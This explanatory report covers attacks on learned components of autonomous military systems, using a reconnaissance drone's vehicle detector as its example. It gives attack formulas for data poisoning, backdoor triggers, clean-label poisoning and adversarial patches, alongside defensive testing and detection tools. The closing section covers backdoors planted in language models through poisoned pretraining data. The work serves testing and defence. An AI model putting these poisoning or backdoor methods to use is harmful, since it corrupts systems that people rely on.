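# Attacks on machine-learning components in autonomous military systems, and how to test for them

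## How a learned component works, where it can be attacked, and how militaries test

Autonomous military systems are machines that carry out a delegated task, such as searching an area or guarding a perimeter, without continuous human control. Artificial intelligence is one way to build them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes the two because testers judge an autonomous system by how well it performs its mission as a whole, and an AI component mainly by its measured performance. Many AI components are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. This gives an enemy ways to attack them that ordinary software does not, such as tampering with the data during training or crafting inputs that make the finished component err. Researchers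 call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

The running example is a small reconnaissance drone. Its camera sends several images a second to a vehicle detector, a neural network that returns a set of boxes for each image, each with a class ("truck", "tank") and a confidence score. A tracker links boxes from successive images into tracks when they appear to belong to the same vehicle, so a truck that passes under a tree is still treated as the same truck. A planner uses these tracks to decide where the drone flies next and what it reports to the operator. The detector is the only learned component, since engineers wrote the tracker and the planner as ordinary code.

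Later components in this chain can correct an error or make its effects worse. If the detector misses a truck in one image, the tracker fills the gap and nobody notices. If it misses the truck in every image for ten seconds, the track ends, the planner sends the drone elsewhere, and the operator's map shows an empty road. False detections can also disrupt the mission, since a plywood shape that the detector mistakes for a tank can keep the drone in the wrong valley until its battery runs low. An evaluator therefore has to measure both the detector's errors and their effect on the mission, because a low figure for one does not guarantee a low figure for the other.

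### Training lowers an average

To build the detector, developers collect images, and people draw a box around every vehicle and name its class. These boxes and names are the labels. The network itself is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For image xᵢ it produces the output f(xᵢ; θ). A loss function ℓ compares that output with the label yᵢ and gives a large number if the box is misplaced or the class is wrong. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

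L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Software computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect L, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time with the next batch of images.

Training produces a file of numbers, called parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. For example, nobody can open the file and find the entry for "truck".

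If the hand-written tracker loses vehicles too early, an engineer can find the line of code that deletes a track after five empty images, change five to fifteen and rerun the tests. If the detector misses trucks in snow, there is no line about snow to change, so the developers add snowy images and train it again. Retraining can shift every parameter and may well change what the detector does over sand. For testing purposes, the Department of Defense treats hand-written AI as "just software". It considers traditional comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many learned components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and partly because the output depends on the training data in complex ways.

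The formula for L also has no term for *why* a feature lowers the average. If every tank in the dataset stands on gravel, gravel becomes part of the evidence for a tank. An attacker can arrange such a coincidence on purpose. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, and the poisoning rate p is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The average then splits into two parts:

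L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poisoned(θ)

Suppose the poisoned images all show tanks with a small yellow square on the turret, and their labels read "truck". No clean image contains the square, so a network with enough parameters can make both terms small at once. It then labels ordinary tanks correctly but labels tanks with the yellow square as trucks. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 experiment that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The report, numbered AI 100-2, is the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the terms below mostly follow it.

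### Points of attack from data collection to retraining

The detector passes through many hands before it flies, and its training does not necessarily stop there.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Add or alter images; stage scenes for the camera | A source that the dataset draws on, or the ground under the camera |
| Labelling | Swap classes, move or delete boxes | A labeller's account, or a labeller |
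| Pretrained model | Plant a backdoor in the parameters | The model's publisher or its download site |
| Training | Alter code, software libraries, random numbers | An insider, a library's maintainer, a rented computing centre |
| Compression | Exploit or tamper with the conversion to a smaller file | The conversion tool, or the model before conversion |
| Deployment | Replace the model file, or copy it | The update channel, or a captured drone |
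| Sensor input | Paint, netting, printed patterns, decoys | Only the scene |
| Retraining | Feed chosen scenes into the next dataset | The scene, if its images return to the developers |

Developers rarely have enough military imagery, so they may add public images. Vassilev and colleagues note that large public datasets are often lists of links to files on other people's servers, and that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of such a dataset. Using only images from the military's own flights prevents this attack, but the enemy can still influence the data by choosing what to place in view. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a committee that advised the US Air Force, names camouflage, concealment and deception as possible ways to poison training data even when cyber defences hold.

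An attacker who controls the training labels can assign the wrong class to an image. Without that control, the attacker can try clean-label poisoning, which alters the image but keeps its correct label. This typically takes more poisoned examples, but a supervisor who spot-checks the labels won't detect it.

Most teams download a network that somebody else trained on a large general dataset, then train it further on vehicle data, which is called fine-tuning. Whoever made that network could have planted a backdoor, and the team may be unable to audit its parameters the way it can often audit open-source code. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, and researchers have designed some that survive retraining of a network's last few layers on clean data. Training also depends on software that the team did not write. In one demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, an attacker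 worsened performance on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training, without changing the data or labels.

The drone's onboard computer is small, so the developers compress the model, often by rounding its parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers (quantisation). Rounding errors can make a model easier to deceive. Researchers have also built language models that appear benign at full precision but turn harmful after a standard quantisation step. Language models are very different from vehicle detectors, but the result is enough reason to test the compressed model installed on the drone as well as the original.

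Replacing that file through the update channel would be a conventional cyberattack. The National Academies committee thought such threats often outweigh the new ones, and it called limiting the adversary's access the first line of defence. Limiting access does little to protect the next stage, sensor input, because an adversary can attack it with paint, without any access to the drone.

Retraining reopens the early stages to attack. A unit sends its flight images home and the developers add them to the dataset, including some that show scenes the enemy helped to arrange. Most civilian incidents on record took this form. Vassilev and colleagues recount how users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in under 24 hours in 2016, how spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter, and how attackers submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service until it misclassified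 that family. All three attacks relied on continuous updates. A military could retrain less often or exclude operational data, but the detector would then not keep up with changes on the battlefield. The National Academies committee treats this as an inherent trade-off.

Test data need the same protection as training data. If an attacker removes the test scenes that would expose a fault, the detector passes with the fault still in it.

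### Attack types, access and threat models

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models, such as detectors, by what the attacker wants to break. Attacks on *availability* make the component useless or slow. Poisoning can do this by worsening the detector's performance on all inputs, and some inputs can do it by driving up computation and power use, which would shorten a battery-powered drone's flight time. Attacks on *integrity* produce a particular wrong output, such as reporting a tank as a truck. Attacks on *privacy* reveal something about the model or its training data, such as whether the data included images of a certain new vehicle.

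An adversarial input is an input crafted to make a trained model err, and using one is called evasion. An attacker who has the model can find such inputs with the same arithmetic that trained it. Training holds the images fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it, looking for the alteration δ, within some allowed set Δ, that gives

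max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y )

Δ might contain all changes too faint for a person to notice. For the drone, it would more likely contain patterns that fit on a truck's roof, since the enemy has to alter the vehicle rather than the image file. A printed or painted pattern that works this way is called an adversarial patch.

A patch and a backdoor trigger can look alike on a truck, but they call for different tests. An attacker using a backdoor chooses the trigger's design, but needs access to the model's training as well as to the scene. An attacker using a patch needs no access to the training, but has to search for a weakness that the model learned without any tampering. Securing the supply chain therefore helps against backdoors but not against patches.

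The terms *interrogation* and *extraction* come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US rulebook for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems. The manual defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information or responses. NIST's glossary has no entry for interrogation; its nearest term is *query access*, the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. The manual defines extraction as the retrieval of information from data by AI techniques, which is an everyday use of AI, not an attack. NIST's term *model extraction* fits the context better. It refers to an attack in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the replies to work out its structure or parameters. Queries do not yield an exact copy, but an attacker can use a copy that performs similarly to prepare other attacks.

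An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. White-box access means seeing the model's internals, and black-box access means observing only its outputs. Cases in between, such as knowing the design but not the parameters, are called grey-box. A black-box attacker can develop the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in trained for the same task, and then try it on the real one. This often works, because different models trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on similar inputs. The attacker can also query the target directly, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade an image classifier. That many queries are easy to send to a web service, but each query to the drone might mean driving a truck out under new netting and watching whether the aircraft turns to follow, so a thousand would take a very long time.

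Testers reasonably disagree about how much access to the model a simulated attacker should have. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections, but warned that attacks developed on more accessible models may carry over. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a way to learn how a system performs in the worst case. The case for such tests is stronger for a reconnaissance drone, because it flies over the enemy, who may shoot it down and recover the computer with the model on it. Real attackers can also use cruder methods than either side assumes, such as mud or a tarpaulin, which a test limited to sophisticated patterns would miss. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers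 had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

Testers choose which attacks to try by writing down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the drone, the threat model might be that the enemy wants its trucks to go unreported, knows which public network the developers started from but not the final parameters, and can alter the outside of its own vehicles. The testers would then try patches, netting and paint, which they prepare on a surrogate. If the enemy could also have bribed a labeller, they must look for poisoned data too. If the enemy knows that the drone carries a filter against patches, the testers need an adaptive attack, one designed to beat a known defence. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the effect the attacker wanted. For a hidden truck, this rate means little unless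 it is compared with how often the detector misses the same truck unaltered.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Learned components also fail with no enemy involved. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Dirt on a lens, a slowly changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software can also degrade performance, and models cannot robustly detect that an input lies outside what they were trained on. The committee uses the term "AI corruption" for both deliberate and accidental causes, which suits an operator who only needs to know that the output is wrong. The cause matters to a tester, who can count errors on a sample of cold days and expect roughly the same rate next winter, but cannot expect a stable rate under attack, because an enemy who finds one input that causes an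 error will deliberately use it again.

Accuracy on a test set is an average over the conditions in that set, so a high score can hide a weakness. For example, a hypothetical detector finds 96% of vehicles in ordinary scenes, which make up 95% of the test set, but only 10% of vehicles parked in deep shadow beside buildings, which make up the other 5%. Its overall score is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 92%. If an enemy learns of the weakness and parks every truck in deep shadow beside a building, a drone using this detector will find only about one in ten. The enemy has made a condition that was rare in the test set common in the field, without having to craft an adversarial input.

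The gap grows with crafted inputs, because the relevant measure is then the loss under the worst allowed change to each image, and the ordinary score doesn't measure the effect of changes that nobody tried. Vassilev and colleagues report that models optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that models hardened against attack may lose accuracy on clean data.

A backdoored detector can score as well on average as a clean one if no test image contains the yellow square that triggers it. Testers can't try every possible square. A patch of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and testing them all at a million images a second would take about 40 quadrillion years. Some methods use optimisation to search for a likely trigger, but most of them assume a fixed pattern. The National Academies committee calls testing against all possible triggers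 intractable. It proposes that testers simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail, and check whether a monitor on the running system detects the failure.

Measuring average accuracy can still reveal the simplest kind of poisoning, in which an attacker wants the detector to fail on everything. Such an attack lowers accuracy, and a test on images held back from training will usually show the drop.

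### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

US defence testing is of three kinds, and attacks on learned components belong in each. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity, distinguishes the instructions and manuals that set out what the department requires from the guidebooks that explain in detail how practitioners can do it.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and inform the design. Under DoDI 5000.89, the general instruction on testing, it starts while officials are still writing the requirements, so that someone checks early whether each requirement can be measured. It also extends beyond the laboratory. The Department of Defense (2023) reprints a passage of that instruction which calls for actual operators to run end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment, partly to reduce risk in later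 operational tests. For the drone, this is the cheapest stage at which to attack the detector, because the developers are at hand, they can give testers white-box access, and a bad result leads to more training instead of a recall. The National Academies committee wants this stage to involve a well-resourced AI red team, a group that attacks an AI-enabled system on the owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.

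In operational testing, real users operate the whole system under realistic conditions to establish whether it does its job. The tests may show that a detector that looked weak on its own is adequate once the tracker fills the gaps in its detections, or that an operator trusts a map that is wrong. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, describes the director as the defence secretary's senior adviser on operational and live fire testing. For autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09 requires the director to evaluate whether systems under the office's oversight have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The directive does not cover unarmed reconnaissance drones, but the Department of Defense recommends the directive's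 testing principles for all autonomous systems.

Live fire testing examines survivability and lethality. Traditionally, testers shoot at a vehicle to learn whether it and its crew would survive, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to learn whether it destroys them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) now governs it as "full spectrum" testing, which for AI-enabled systems includes attacks on the learned components. The same reasoning applies to the drone, because an enemy can stop it from reporting the truck either by shooting it or by putting a pattern on the truck's roof. The pattern leaves no wreckage to show the operator that anything has gone wrong.

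## A military vehicle detector trained on poisoned images

Most research on data poisoning concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Much less concerns detectors like the drone's. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested whether a published poisoning attack would work on a military vehicle detector and whether existing tools would find the poisoned images.

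They first had to build a dataset, because public collections of military images are scarce. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, combines pictures from public online sources and contains 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes (civilian car, military truck and military tank). The set is small, the vehicles are large in the frame, and most of the pictures were taken from the ground rather than from above, as a drone would see them, so the results are only a first indication of what might happen to the drone's detector.

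### How a backdoor forms

The attack they chose derives from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs with a sticker added and the label "speed limit". They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), each about the size of a Post-it note. With each sticker, the network classified more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained on clean data. They also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

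A much simplified detector shows why accuracy on clean images hardly moves. Suppose it decides between tank and truck with one score:

s = a·h + b·q

Here h measures how much the vehicle looks like a tank, q is 1 if a yellow square is in view and 0 if not, and training sets the weights a and b. A positive score s means "tank". At first b is 0, so a typical tank with a·h = 4 has a score of 4, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to 98% confidence.

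The attacker then adds poisoned images of tanks with the square, labeled "truck". The detector at first classifies them as tanks with high confidence, so their loss is large. Shrinking a would reduce that loss, but it would also lower the score of every clean tank, and most images are clean. Making b negative reduces the loss without changing any clean image's score, because q is 0 in all of them. Training therefore lowers b on every poisoned image, and the clean images have no effect on it. Once b reaches −8, a tank with the square scores −4, which the detector reports as a 98% probability of a truck, while a clean tank still scores 4.

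A real network has to learn to compute q from pixels. This is usually easy, since the square looks much the same in every poisoned image while tanks vary with angle, light and mud. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks on a standard set of small images and found that the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. A tester can't rely on that early drop, because *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases but also some BadNets attacks in which the network learned the poison more slowly than the clean data and still ended up with a strong backdoor.

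Nothing in this process identifies the square as part of an attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. The network uses the square as evidence in the same way it would use gravel that appeared under every tank in the training images.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong, and therefore how conspicuous, a trigger has to be. They used an exactly solvable model with a single neuron, in which the attacker poisons a share p of one class with a trigger of strength α. The required α grows as p^(−1/2) if the model cannot learn new features, but only as p^(−1/4) if it can. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must therefore be ten times stronger in the first case but only about three times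 stronger in the second. Clean accuracy changes in proportion to p², which is tiny when p is small. Experiments on three sets of small images showed the same gap. An auditor who estimates the risk with a linear model, which cannot learn new features, will therefore underestimate it.

### Poisoning the vehicle detector

A detector returns boxes as well as classes, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) built backdoors that make the detector report an object where there is none, change the class of the object under the trigger, change the class of every object in the image, or make the detector miss an object. Liezenga and colleagues chose to change the class of every object, which *BadDet* calls global misclassification. In the *BadDet* experiment with this attack, 30% of the training images had a chessboard pattern of 49 by 49 pixels in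 the top-left corner, and every object in those images was labeled "person". The trigger then changed the class of 47% to 76% of objects, depending on the network and the dataset.

The false label in the military version was "military truck". Liezenga and colleagues replaced the chessboard with a colourful patch that seemed more realistic, and blended it into the picture at 80% strength to imitate changing light or partial cover. They tried nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels across. They fine-tuned two ready-made detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on MilCivVeh for 30 passes. The F1 score in the table combines false and missed detections into one number, where 100 is perfect. The ranges cover the nine patch sizes.

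| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attacker had to poison 40% of the training images to succeed about half the time. That much poisoning lowered the F1 score on clean images by 18 to 32 points, a drop that any test on correctly labelled images would reveal. Patch size had no consistent effect, so a real attacker would have to choose it by trial and error, presumably without access to the defender's training.

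Even these success rates probably overstate how well the patch worked. The poisoned detectors also called many vehicles trucks when no patch was present, often at a similar or higher rate. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and that the patch had little effect. In the simplified detector, this happens if the network never builds q. It can then reduce the loss on the poisoned images only by changing a, which also makes its results on clean images worse. The patch's position may be part of the reason. It was in a corner of the image, so the network had to connect it with vehicles elsewhere, which Chan and colleagues also found harder than learning a patch on the object itself.

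A tester who measures a backdoor therefore needs two controls. The first is to run the poisoned model on the same images without the trigger, which shows how many errors come from bad labels. The second is to run a clean model on images with the trigger, to count the errors caused by the patch covering part of the vehicle. Chan and colleagues ran the second control for their disappearance attack, and fewer than 5% of objects disappeared from the clean model's detections.

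Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found another way the success rate misleads. A detector can put two boxes on one object, one with the attacker's class and one with the correct class. They repeated BadDet's attack on single objects using COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. The false class appeared on over 99% of triggered objects, but the correct class also remained on 45% to 76% of them. Two of the four detector designs still produced some duplicates even at a poisoning rate of 100%. They concluded that poisoned data alone does not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector.

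Their results include an exception that matters for the drone, which might well carry a small YOLO model. When the old attack was used against YOLOv5 on traffic signs, the detector gave the false class to 97% of triggered signs and the correct class to only 3%. On photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, the figures were 82% and 22%. The weak result on MilCivVeh may be due more to the particular attack and the small dataset than to YOLO detectors in general.

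### Poison with correct labels

All the attacks so far need false labels, which an inspector can see. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did without them. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph t, of a fish, to pass as a dog. The attacker starts from a dog photograph b and searches for an image x that makes this sum small:

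‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. The first term pulls this list close to the fish photograph's list, and the second keeps x looking like the dog to a person, so a labeller marks it "dog". Training then shifts the network's decision boundary so that x is classified as a dog. Because the fish photograph's list is so close to x's, the photograph is classified as a dog too.

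One poisoned image among about 1,800 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the victim retrained only the last layer of a known network, and that layer had more weights than there were training images. When the victim retrained every layer, attacks with about 50 poisoned images succeeded in up to 60% of trials. The attack works only on the chosen photograph, which limits its use against a drone that sees a truck from a slightly different angle in every frame.

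Later work removed some of these restrictions. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisons for networks whose details the attacker does not know, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the method to networks trained from scratch. Others have combined correct labels with a trigger, which is harder than it sounds. In the simplified detector, training on a truck with a yellow square and the label "truck" barely changes b, because the network already classifies that image correctly. Some attackers solve this by subtly altering the truck's own features, so that the square becomes the more useful clue.

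Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested image classifiers against four recent attacks that use triggers but keep the training labels correct. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered images. Detectors have so far been more resistant. Dunnett and colleagues re-measured a clean-label attack meant to make detectors miss objects, and found that it worked on 32% to 38% of objects in COCO. Liezenga and colleagues expect stealthy attacks of this kind to be much more dangerous than BadDet if someone fully adapts them to detectors.

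### Finding the poisoned images

Some defences examine the trained model for traces of a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues preferred tools that need only the images, because a developer can run them before training and with any detector. They scored each tool by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

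Four of the tools came from factory inspection, where they detect scratches and dents. Three of these scored about 0.5 on COCO, so the team did not try them on the military images. The fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.54 on MilCivVeh. Such tools learn what a normal product looks like, and probably fail here because street scenes vary so much. PAD, a tool for locating and removing adversarial patches, did well on MilCivVeh (0.90) but poorly on COCO (0.63), and was so slow that the team had to run it on only a tenth of the COCO images.

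The team's own tool, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder. This is a network that squeezes an image into a much shorter description and then rebuilds the image from it. It learns to rebuild ordinary scenes well, and tends to do worse on a garish printed square. AutoDetect works in four steps:

1. The autoencoder, trained only on COCO, rebuilds the image, and the software records the error at every pixel.
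2. A window of 25 by 25 pixels slides across the picture one pixel at a time, and the software averages the error inside each window.
3. The same calculation on a small set of clean images shows how large window errors normally are. For MilCivVeh this took 99 images.
4. If the worst window in a new image lies beyond a chosen percentile of the normal errors, AutoDetect flags the image.

It scored 0.94 on MilCivVeh, 0.97 on COCO and 0.97 on VOC2007, another public set. Those tests contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, but an auditor would see a far smaller share of poisoned ones. Suppose a tool catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 images with 250 poisoned, it flags about 240 poisoned images and nearly 5,000 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 22 is poisoned. The tool is still useful, because people have to inspect only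 about 5,200 images instead of 100,000. The percentile in the last step does not directly set the false-alarm rate, because an image of 320 by 320 pixels has 87,616 overlapping windows and the test uses the worst one. Testers therefore have to measure false alarms on their own clean images.

AutoDetect's main weakness is small patches. With the standard window, its score on COCO falls to 0.53 for 15-pixel patches and 0.50 for 10-pixel patches. In Liezenga and colleagues' attack tests at a 30% poisoning rate, the highest success rates came from a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3 and a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10, although the researchers doubt that such small patches can poison a detector well enough to matter. Bad labels may explain some of these results. AutoDetect also had more trouble finding a patch with a picture of a banana than the other two designs, and none of the three was an adaptive attack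 that tried to keep the rebuilding error low. The team inserted every patch digitally and did not check whether removing the flagged images and retraining gets rid of the backdoor.

### What a random audit can find

The simplest check is for people to look at a random sample of the training data. Suppose the drone's developers hold 100,000 images and inspect 1,000. Each poisoned image has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. If there are K poisoned images, the chance that the sample contains none of them is very nearly

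0.99ᴷ

This is about 8% for K = 250 and about 61% for K = 50. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned image, the developers would need to inspect about 1,200 images for K = 250 and about 5,800 for K = 50.

Inspectors may draw a poisoned image without recognising it. A deleted box or a tank labelled "truck" is plain to anyone who compares the picture with its label, and at the poisoning rates in the MilCivVeh experiments a short audit would probably find one. With 30% of images poisoned, ten random pictures would all be clean only about 3% of the time. Clean-label poison is harder to spot. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image and left the label correct. If inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images they see, the chance that the audit of 1,000 images finds nothing rises from 8% to 70% with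 250 poisoned images in the dataset, and from 61% to 93% with 50. With 250, it would take about 7,100 inspections to bring the chance back down to 8%.

Records of where each image came from can improve these odds. Suppose all 50 poisoned images came from one contractor who supplied 5,000. If the developers use their 1,000 inspections on a random sample of that contractor's images, the chance of drawing no poisoned images is below 1 in 50,000. If they pick the wrong contractor, they find nothing, so it makes sense to sample every source and inspect more images from the less trusted ones.

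### Cleaning a dataset from a few verified images

Two methods from late 2026 start from a few expert-checked images. For a dataset with ten classes, Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses two clean images per class and two confirmed poisons, 22 images in total. A network trained on unrelated pictures turns every image into a list of numbers, which SAGE uses to compare each unchecked image with the 22. The checked images vote "clean" or "poisoned", with more similar images counting for more, and SAGE discards the unchecked image if "poisoned" gets at least half of the weighted vote.

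In a set of 50,000 images with 500 clean-label poisons, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average and discarded 1.5% to 2% of the data. This cut the attacks' success rate from up to 100% of trials to at most 5%. A rival method, EPIC, also reached 5% in one of these tests, but it discarded about 20,000 images. SAGE was less effective against the four attacks that use triggers, which still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered images.

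An audit is the obvious source of the two confirmed poisons. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 200 would contain about two, but inspectors who recognize only 14% of the poisons they see would need to check about 1,400 images to identify two. SAGE also needs clean examples, and when Han and colleagues picked them without balancing the classes, it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. In a military dataset, the discarded images could be of rare but important scenes, such as vehicles in snow.

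*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires only 30 clean images per class and no confirmed poisons. It first trains a classifier on the suspect data, which may teach the classifier the backdoor. From the classifier's internal description of each image, it then subtracts the closest matching mixture of clean images from the same class. One image with an unusual remainder is weak evidence of poisoning, but when the remainders of many images in a class point in the same direction, those images probably share a trigger. Across twelve attacks on three sets of small images, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After retraining on the cleaned data, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

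Both methods were built for classifiers, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that defences which assume one label per image do not transfer to detectors. A drone image may show four vehicles with the trigger on only one. Developers could cut out each labelled vehicle and run the cleaning method on the cut-outs. That might catch a patch on a relabelled tank, but it would miss a disappearance attack, because the attacker has deleted the bounding box needed to cut out the vehicle.

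### Is a closed military dataset safe?

The argument against worrying about poisoning is that outsiders cannot reach military training data. Liezenga and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an enemy to add invisible noise to images under strict security, and their results suggest that cruder poison would be noticed. A closed dataset does rule out the cheapest attack, which is to buy expired internet domains that an image collection links to. Han and colleagues recount how an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale collection this way. In a dataset of 100,000 images, that share would be ten images, far fewer than any of the detector attacks above used.

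But few projects can keep their data closed, since working without open datasets and pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible, as Liezenga and colleagues point out. Contractors are a more serious problem. A contractor who labels images can do everything that Chan and colleagues did, and one who runs the training can also change the loss function. Dunnett and colleagues did this by adding a penalty whenever the network recognised an object carrying the trigger. The detector then missed 97% to 98% of triggered objects in COCO, and 60% to 85% of real traffic signs in photographs. Auditing the dataset would not reveal the penalty, since it is in the training code.

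Retraining on images from the field also gives the enemy a way to poison the training data. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that the enemy could put patches on vehicles or buildings it expects the defender to film. The enemy would not control the labels, so this would be a clean-label attack. For example, it could paint a yellow square on its trucks for several months, while the defender's annotators correctly label them as trucks, and then paint the same square on its tanks. Results from the simplified detector suggest that the effect would be weak if the trucks are easy to recognise, and stronger if netting or distance hides most of their features, which the enemy can arrange. Nobody in the work described here has tried this attack on a military detector.

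The evidence that detectors need very high poisoning rates is also limited. The MilCivVeh experiments covered only global misclassification, but an enemy facing a reconnaissance drone would rather have the detector miss its vehicles entirely. Chan and colleagues tried a disappearance attack on sheep with only 1% of the training images poisoned. With the trigger present, 37% of the sheep went undetected, compared with 5% for a clean model. That is too unreliable to hide a convoy on its own, but the poisoning rate was a twentieth of the 20% used in their main disappearance tests, and an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Until someone repeats the experiment with military vehicles seen from the air, testers have little reason to treat a poisoning rate of 1% as harmless.

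## Poison that enters through a pretrained model

The drone's developers can audit their vehicle images carefully and still know nothing about the data used to train the pretrained network they started from. The best evidence on how little poisoned data it takes to corrupt such a network comes from language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Their first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses huge collections of web pages, so anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia may be able to add to the training data.

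### 250 documents in models of four sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The team trained some of the smaller models on half or double the standard amount to vary the clean data without changing the model.

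The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They measured the effect as perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

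A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity then rose by more than 200.

They then repeated the test with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. This time they continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the percentage.

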